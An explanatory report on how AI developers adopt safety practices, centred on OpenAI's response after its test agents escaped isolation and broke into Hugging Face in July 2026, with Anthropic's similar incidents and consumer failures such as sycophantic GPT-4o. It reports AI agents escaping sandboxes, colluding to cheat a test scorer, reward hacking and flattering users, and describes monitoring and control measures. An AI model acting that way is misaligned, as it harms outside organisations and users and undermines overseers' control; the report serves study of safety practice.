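# How AI developers adopt safety practices after incidents and personnel changes

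## Safety practices and what it means to adopt one

A safety practice is a repeatable measure that a company takes to reduce the harm its AI models could do. These practices include testing models before release, filtering what users can get from them, watching for misuse, guarding the models against theft, and writing down the conditions under which the company would stop work. Some companies have adopted most of them and others very few, and companies tend to adopt new practices in bursts. Knowing what sets off a burst, and whether any of the practices are still in place a year later, would help anyone who wants AI companies to be more careful.

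Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, matter most here. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine leading companies. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is European (Mistral). Seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Four of the nine companies did not return the institute's questionnaire, so some of the low marks may reflect missing information as much as poor safety practices.

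### The kinds of practice

Pre-release tests are meant to show what a model can do. Some are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people attack the model to try to make it misbehave. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that OpenAI tested its deep research tool and concluded that, before the company added safeguards, the tool was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of a weakness in such tests, which is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

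A misuse filter works while people are using the model. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, uses additional AI models to read prompts and answers and block a narrow class of harmful answers. Monitoring is slower but covers a wider range of misuse. Staff and software look through usage for signs of abuse and act on what they find. OpenAI, for instance, regularly publishes reports on malicious users it has disrupted. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights because a thief who copied them would have the model without the filters.

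A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

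Some frameworks also contain rules for stopping work. In its framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the danger. METR examined twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found that eight had conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, including Anthropic, which did so in its 2026 policy revision.

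### Five levels of adoption

"The company has adopted X" can mean very different things. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Announced: the company has told the public that it intends to do something.
2. Written into policy: the company has put the practice into a standing document, with some account of when it applies.
3. Carried out: staff are doing it.
4. Checked by outsiders: people whom the company does not control have examined whether it happens and whether it works.
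5. Required by law: the company breaks the law if it stops.

Companies do not always take these steps in order. Z.ai has no published safety framework, yet the Future of Life Institute credits it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. xAI has published a framework with thresholds, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. Scholars of organisations call a gap between stated policy and actual conduct "decoupling", and voluntary promises seem prone to it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights.

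### An illustration: Anthropic's safeguards against help with weapons

Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons involve every level of adoption, though some only slightly. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 3 (ASL-3) would cover, among others, models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised not to release an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had attacked it for many dozens of hours per topic and failed to extract seriously useful help. It also promised to detect misuse automatically, to improve security for the weights, and to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The company guessed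 that these constraints might start to matter within a year or two.

For twenty months, the ASL-3 safeguards were mostly a written commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of how they would work, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The four planned layers were access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions). In the same update, Anthropic acknowledged small lapses under the existing policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

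Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore activated the safeguards as a precaution. It also wanted to practice running and debugging them before it strictly needed them.

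To build the classifiers, Anthropic's staff first listed which uses of the model they would prohibit, which were borderline, and which were clearly acceptable. They used this list to generate artificial prompts and answers, then trained language models on them to block the prohibited kind. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, while Anthropic considered extending them to some of the other types. Slower monitoring systems checked for anything the classifiers had missed. A bounty programme paid outsiders who found jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and vetted organisations with legitimate needs could get exemptions.

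Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. The most distinctive one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights of a large model are very large files, so under a tight limit a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft.

The company implemented a somewhat narrower standard than it had first written. In 2023 it promised that even a state could steal the weights only at significant expense. Its 2025 controls were aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers, and a policy revision on 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope.

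There was even less outside checking. External experts tested the model and bounty hunters attacked the classifiers, but Anthropic itself judged that its deployment measures met its standard. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an external review of Anthropic's published risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Rivals took similar steps within months. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged lacking definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent's safeguards included refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. Google DeepMind also applied stronger protections to a new model because, according to Bengio and colleagues, its tests could not rule out that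 the model could contribute to biological weapons.

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union acted last, and have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These rules require developers to have and publish a policy, which is much less demanding than requiring them to run a particular bioweapons classifier. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy encouraged rivals' frameworks and helped inform these rules. It may be right, but it is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

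### What might set off a change

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety boundary, for example by getting out of a sealed test environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An event can be both, as when a model gets out of its test environment and could have done serious harm but damages nothing. But usage varies. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) count near misses as one type of incident, alongside events that did real harm, and note that the field had no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their examples of harm include a $25.6 million AI-assisted fraud and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

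A norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was one for safety frameworks. Anthropic credits it with first suggesting responsible scaling policies, and its evaluation team, which later became METR, advised Anthropic on the text of its policy. Anthropic then became a norm entrepreneur too, hoping that its policy would lead other companies to compete on safety.

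Several things may prompt a company to adopt a safety practice. It may suffer an incident itself, or change its practice because of somebody else's accident, which is known as vicarious learning. A sudden, harmful and widely noticed accident may put the problem on the political agenda, and political scientists call this a focusing event. People with strong views on safety may join a company, or leave it and explain why in public. Norm entrepreneurs may persuade managers or staff. A rival may publish a policy first, or release a model without waiting for one. Regulators may demand a practice or threaten to. A company's own tests may also indicate that a model is at or near a threshold the company set earlier, as happened with Claude Opus 4. The spread of a practice from one organisation to others over time is called diffusion.

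### Telling cause from sequence

A practice that follows an event was not necessarily caused by it. This mistake is especially easy to make with AI companies because they change their safeguards and policies so often. Anthropic issued versions of its scaling policy on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. A revision would have followed any incident between the first and last of those dates within about five weeks, even if Anthropic had ignored the incident. Four tests help determine whether an event led to a practice.

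The simplest test of whether an event prompted a safety practice is timing. Both the change and the preparation for it have to come after the event. Anthropic had promised its weapons safeguards in 2023 and outlined their design in 2024, so an event in the spring of 2025 could at most have sped them up. But outsiders can apply this test only to events they know about, so a company that responds to an undisclosed near miss will appear to have acted unprompted.

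The developer's stated reason for adopting a practice is also evidence. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic cited test results and the pace of progress but no incident. A stated reason is stronger evidence if it is specific and the company recorded it at the time rather than years later. But companies choose which reasons to publish, and a company facing lawsuits over an accident may prefer not to connect its new safeguards to the accident.

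The new practice should also fit the failure. A limit on outgoing data is a sensible response to an attempted theft of model weights, but not to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A close match between a failure and a specific remedy is decent evidence of a link. A broad practice, such as more testing before release, fits almost any failure, so the match is only weak evidence.

The hardest test to run is a comparison with developers that the event did not affect. If they changed at the same time and in the same way, something other than the event probably caused the change. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their 2025 weapons safeguards within months of Anthropic. They may have been imitating Anthropic, but it is equally possible that all three companies' models had become good at biology at about the same time. OpenAI had published the current version of its framework,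 with its own rule for such models, in April 2025, a month before Anthropic switched its protections on. The comparison also cannot show whether the frameworks made the difference, because all three companies had one. Testing that would require a developer with an equally capable model and no framework. Public incidents are harder still to test this way, because the news reaches every developer within a day or so and none is wholly unaffected. The best available comparison is usually between companies that were more and less exposed, and there are only about a dozen companies to compare.

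## How an incident changes practice: OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, and no human had told them to attack anyone outside that environment.

OpenAI's response is probably the best-documented case of an AI developer changing its practice after an incident, because the company published dated accounts of it from July to November. Less than three weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have crossed the most serious cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Either event could have led to new safeguards, so it is harder to tell what caused the changes.

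### Detection and the first halts

OpenAI had warnings for weeks, but it treated these near misses as faults to repair. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates one warning to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an unapproved message channel and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

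The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know whose system it was and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

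OpenAI began halting work before it disclosed the break-in. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test from running, cut off outbound network access for a large part of its research environment, and required stronger isolation there. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then reviewed this work item by item to decide what could resume. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the internal research model responsible for most of the break-in, and of models derived from it. In its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

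OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had also reassigned a quarter of its product engineers to work only on security, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He called the effort the company's first security sprint.

### Diagnosis

OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explains that it later concluded the models were also misaligned, meaning that they pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. This mattered because better isolation does not reduce a model's inclination to break out.

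OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with the technical report, traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some agents had earned rewards by cheating, which made later cheating more likely. The hacking test then put them under pressure, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

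The company also found gaps in its safeguards. It had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but had not run it on these tests.

### The Astra finding and the new requirements

OpenAI announced the Astra finding on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Because the framework's rules for Critical models also apply during development, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

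On 18 August, OpenAI set out broader requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everything works as planned, a dangerous run could therefore continue for up to an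 hour after the system detects it.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported outside experts' estimate that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

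### Restarting and writing it down

Research could resume only once it met the new isolation and monitoring requirements. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI also wanted evidence from smaller training runs that its safeguards worked and its models behaved well. It described these conditions only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the largest run on 28 August while holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

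In August OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 November it published a fuller account of its practices, *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI mostly acted before it wrote policy, and its improvised halts later became standing rules, whereas Anthropic had written down its weapons safeguards long before it used them.

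The November account also described a second escape. On 20 September a model in training got round the network isolation and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

The September escape reflects badly on the new isolation, but OpenAI's response is good evidence that its practice had changed. In June its staff had seen agents moving through the research network and let the test continue. In September OpenAI halted work on all of its strongest models after an apparently smaller breach. Both accounts come from OpenAI, though, and it had more reason to be careful in September because investigators and prosecutors were watching.

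### Break-in or Astra?

The halts of late July cannot have been a response to the Astra finding, because OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until the night of 6 August. OpenAI did not announce when the two-week pause began, but on 18 August it wrote about the pause in the past tense. If the full two weeks had passed by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, also before the Astra finding. On 1 September OpenAI also described it as a pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems, so the break-in was probably the main reason for it.

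The steps from 7 August onwards, including the extra controls on Astra, the wider monitoring requirements and the promised rewrite of the framework, are more mixed. Some of the preparation predates both events. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and had been developing many of the alignment methods since well before July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the break-in, describes how the company paused internal access to another model after new kinds of failure, then used those failures to build new tests. The break-in sped up some work that OpenAI had already begun.

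On 18 August OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for its new safeguards, and added that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. Eight days later it described its stronger safeguards as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. These statements are compatible, but the emphasis shifted. After its models broke into another firm, OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the safeguards as planned progress, so its remark to reporters deserves less weight than the details of what changed.

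Many of those details match specific failures in July:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover the hacking tests | It must cover all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools |
| On-call staff let a suspicious test continue | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false |
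| Leaders missed the significance of what another team had seen | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop or restart a run |
| Agents kept going on tasks that seemed impossible | Training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Training teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions |

Other measures make sense for Astra, a model that criminals would like to use or steal, but they would have done little to stop the July break-in. These include stronger protection for the model's weights, early testing by government agencies and limited access to its hacking abilities.

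Comparing OpenAI with other developers is difficult because several of them soon found incidents of their own, so a comparison within OpenAI is more useful. The new monitoring covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in but had been rated "High" by OpenAI, one level below Critical. OpenAI would have had much less reason to include Sol if the Astra finding had been the only trigger. Only the additional rule, which covers all tool use, not just training and tests, is specific to Astra.

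The two causes are partly connected, however. One of the models that gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, though it was trained differently. OpenAI's staff may also have been more willing after July to believe that a model was dangerous. Most likely, the break-in caused the July halts and the extension of monitoring to research, while the framework would have slowed Astra even without it.

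### Anthropic checks its own tests

On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, its rival Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it did so because of OpenAI's report. This is about as clear a case of vicarious learning as an outsider could find, because Anthropic gave a specific reason, put it on record within days, and chose a remedy that fit the problem.

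Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that hosted the tests. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had noticed nothing. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR and described in a later assessment.

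Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the review. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what it did next. The company built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they run, then ends the task and alerts a human. It also moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

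Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards now also have to commit to a set of practices. They should block internet access by default, check that each task is solvable, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which stay clear even if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "you do not have internet access" would be false in that case.

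Some of the measures in that post predated the summer's incidents. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It acknowledged that this effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies, a gap that OpenAI's disclosure exposed.

### Anthropic's case against a pause

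Anthropic initially reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about slowing down. In a risk report on 14 August, it cited the recent incidents and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But it did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, because these prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* explains.

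Anthropic had some grounds for treating its situation as different. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, while Anthropic's had used a connection that people had left open by mistake. In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

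But by the end of August, Anthropic itself described two alignment problems behind the incidents. The models had been too willing to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In the risk report, Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability. Anthropic therefore cannot be very sure that its safeguards are keeping up.

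The companies differed less in practice than the public argument suggested, since both halted some risky work and continued the rest. Anthropic's weeks-long pause in higher-risk training was one of the changes it said it had made over the previous month, so it probably overlapped with the report that argued against a pause. OpenAI never stopped all training.

### What critics said

The earliest complaint was about secrecy. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in July Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also wanted the details, and $100 million worth of computing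 power for cyber defence. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review, and published its technical report about five weeks after the disclosure.

That report answered many of the questions but drew attention to the ignored alerts, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on. OpenAI was not quite consistent about them. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in the blog post of the same day that they "should have".

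Delangue also argued that closely tracking what agents do is a basic practice. OpenAI answered that it had always monitored its highest-risk work closely, which implies that it had misjudged which work was high-risk. Another objection was that the new monitors rely on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal the models' real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company knew of this problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

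In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". According to the blogger thezvi, either the problem extended beyond the models exposed to the agents' message board, or OpenAI had not rolled back all of those models. OpenAI had not said which was true.

By November, California was suing OpenAI over the break-in. Altman called the incident a complete error but rejected the state's account of it. Infobae reported that he also defended releasing systems in stages, arguing that some risks appear only in real use. This is a weak answer to the complaints about July, because the model behind most of the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the warnings came from OpenAI's own network.

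Toner welcomed the training pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdowns at both companies a good first step but objected that they were ad hoc. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The article also reports that some in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter on slowing AI development, and that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The letter or the risk of losing researchers may have contributed, but neither would explain why so many of the new rules match particular failures in July.

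Outside checking was limited at first. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the week OpenAI defined as the incident, and that the agents had worked together for days to get cheating past the test's scorer. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But the investigators were studying the models' behaviour, so their work could not settle whether OpenAI's staff had responded properly or whether the new safeguards were adequate.

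METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents to examine whether a developer's planned remedies deal with the root causes. The Decoder reported that these investigations could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements partly to commitments it had made to the White House. METR's work includes assessing the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

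## Why some AI incidents change practice and others do not

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI halted research within days and later rewrote many of its rules. Most AI incidents lead to much smaller changes. Consumer products are a good place to look for the reasons, because OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI have all had serious public failures and responded very differently.

### Five incidents in consumer products

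In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

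During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI came close to catching the problem before the launch, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so it launched it. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good.

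Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, after several lawsuits, it went much further. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, limit them to two hours a day in the meantime, and introduce age checks.

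Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods (The Star, *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls*, 2025). OpenAI has denied causing his death. On 26 August, as the lawsuit made headlines, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more about distressed users after its next major update, but recent cases had persuaded it to speak sooner. The lawsuit probably sped up work already under way.

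OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the launch on 29 September. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and receive a warning if human reviewers see signs that their child is in acute distress. But the controls apply only if a parent and teenager agree to link their accounts, so they don't help teenagers whose parents never set them up. The teenager can also unlink the accounts later, though OpenAI then notifies the parent.

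OpenAI closed some of that gap in August 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI introduces ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company now automatically applies teenage settings to users who say they are under 18 or whom it estimates to be under 18. Its software can still misjudge a user's age, but the protection no longer depends on parents.

The other two cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within about a day xAI had started deleting posts and had removed an instruction that encouraged politically incorrect answers. It apologised a few days later and blamed a change to the code around the model.

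The second Grok scandal was much worse. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. According to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*, X dismissed the early criticism as media lies and Musk responded with laughing emojis. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned at the start of January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which placed the blame on users.

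Regulators moved faster than xAI. According to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, the British regulator Ofcom contacted X about the deepfakes on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. xAI later pledged to improve, but in June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform.

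| Incident | Time to first response | Practice adopted | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | 2 days after the full release; rollback began on day 3 | Sycophancy tests; behaviour problems can block a launch | OpenAI reported less sycophancy in its next main model, but outsiders cannot easily check the launch rule |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | About 4 months after the death, but as soon as the lawsuit made headlines; controls followed 34 days later | Parental controls, then automatic settings for teenagers | Yes, and OpenAI extended them in August 2026 |
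| Sewell Setzer's death; lawsuit in October 2024 | Same day as the lawsuit | Limits on sexual chats, then a ban on open-ended chats for minors a year later | Australia's online safety regulator lists the ban as in force from 25 November 2025 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | About 1 day | Removal of an instruction | The fix was too narrow to prevent the image scandal |
| Grok's sexualised images, from late 2025 | Days or weeks, depending on the starting date; X blamed users | A pledge to improve | Poorly: the problem persisted in June 2026 |

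The dates in the table make companies look better if their failures become public quickly. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit over Adam Raine at once, but if his parents are right, its safeguards had failed months before. Companies seem to respond to publicity or a legal claim, which may come long after the harm.

### Which features matter?

How quickly a developer responds seems to depend most on how easy the fix is. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and could restore it in about a day. In July 2025 xAI only had to delete posts and edit Grok's instructions. xAI was much slower to deal with Grok's image scandal. Grok had a "spicy mode" for explicit content, so a strict block would have meant giving up part of the product.

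Developers sometimes change their practices even when doing so is expensive. Character.AI went ahead with its ban even though it affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI's research halts after the July 2026 break-in were also expensive.

Legal exposure is the best explanation for the two teenage safety cases. Both companies responded on or about the day a lawsuit became news, and both later went further while more claims arrived. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, and said that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. Its stated reasons may be incomplete because it was being sued.

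OpenAI continued to face legal pressure after it improved its safeguards. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated lawsuits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. Continuing legal claims may help explain why OpenAI kept adding protections long after the first news reports.

The Grok image scandal is strong evidence that legal exposure alone is not enough to change practice. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. But investigations take a long time, and a company may decide to wait and fight. The GPT-4o case suggests that legal exposure is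 not necessary either, since OpenAI withdrew the update before any court or regulator was involved.

The effect of legal exposure is hard to separate from the effect of an identifiable victim. The families of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer could describe what had happened to them, and those families also sued. A quick response does not require an identifiable victim, since the sycophantic GPT-4o had no comparable victim when OpenAI withdrew it. Grok's images showed real people, some of them famous, and still did not bring a quick response.

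Whether an incident harms the developer itself may matter more. Sycophancy threatened the quality of a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using each week. Grok's antisemitic posts embarrassed xAI directly. In the image scandal, by contrast, many of the people harmed had never used Grok, and the users who harmed them were getting what they had asked for. The GPT-4o case fits this explanation only partly, because users in the trial had liked the flattering version, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep it. Only the complaints afterwards showed that it was bad for the company.

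The lawsuits moved some of the harm from families to developers, which may be the main way legal exposure changes practice. The July 2026 break-in is a partial exception to this pattern because the main victim was another company, although OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems.

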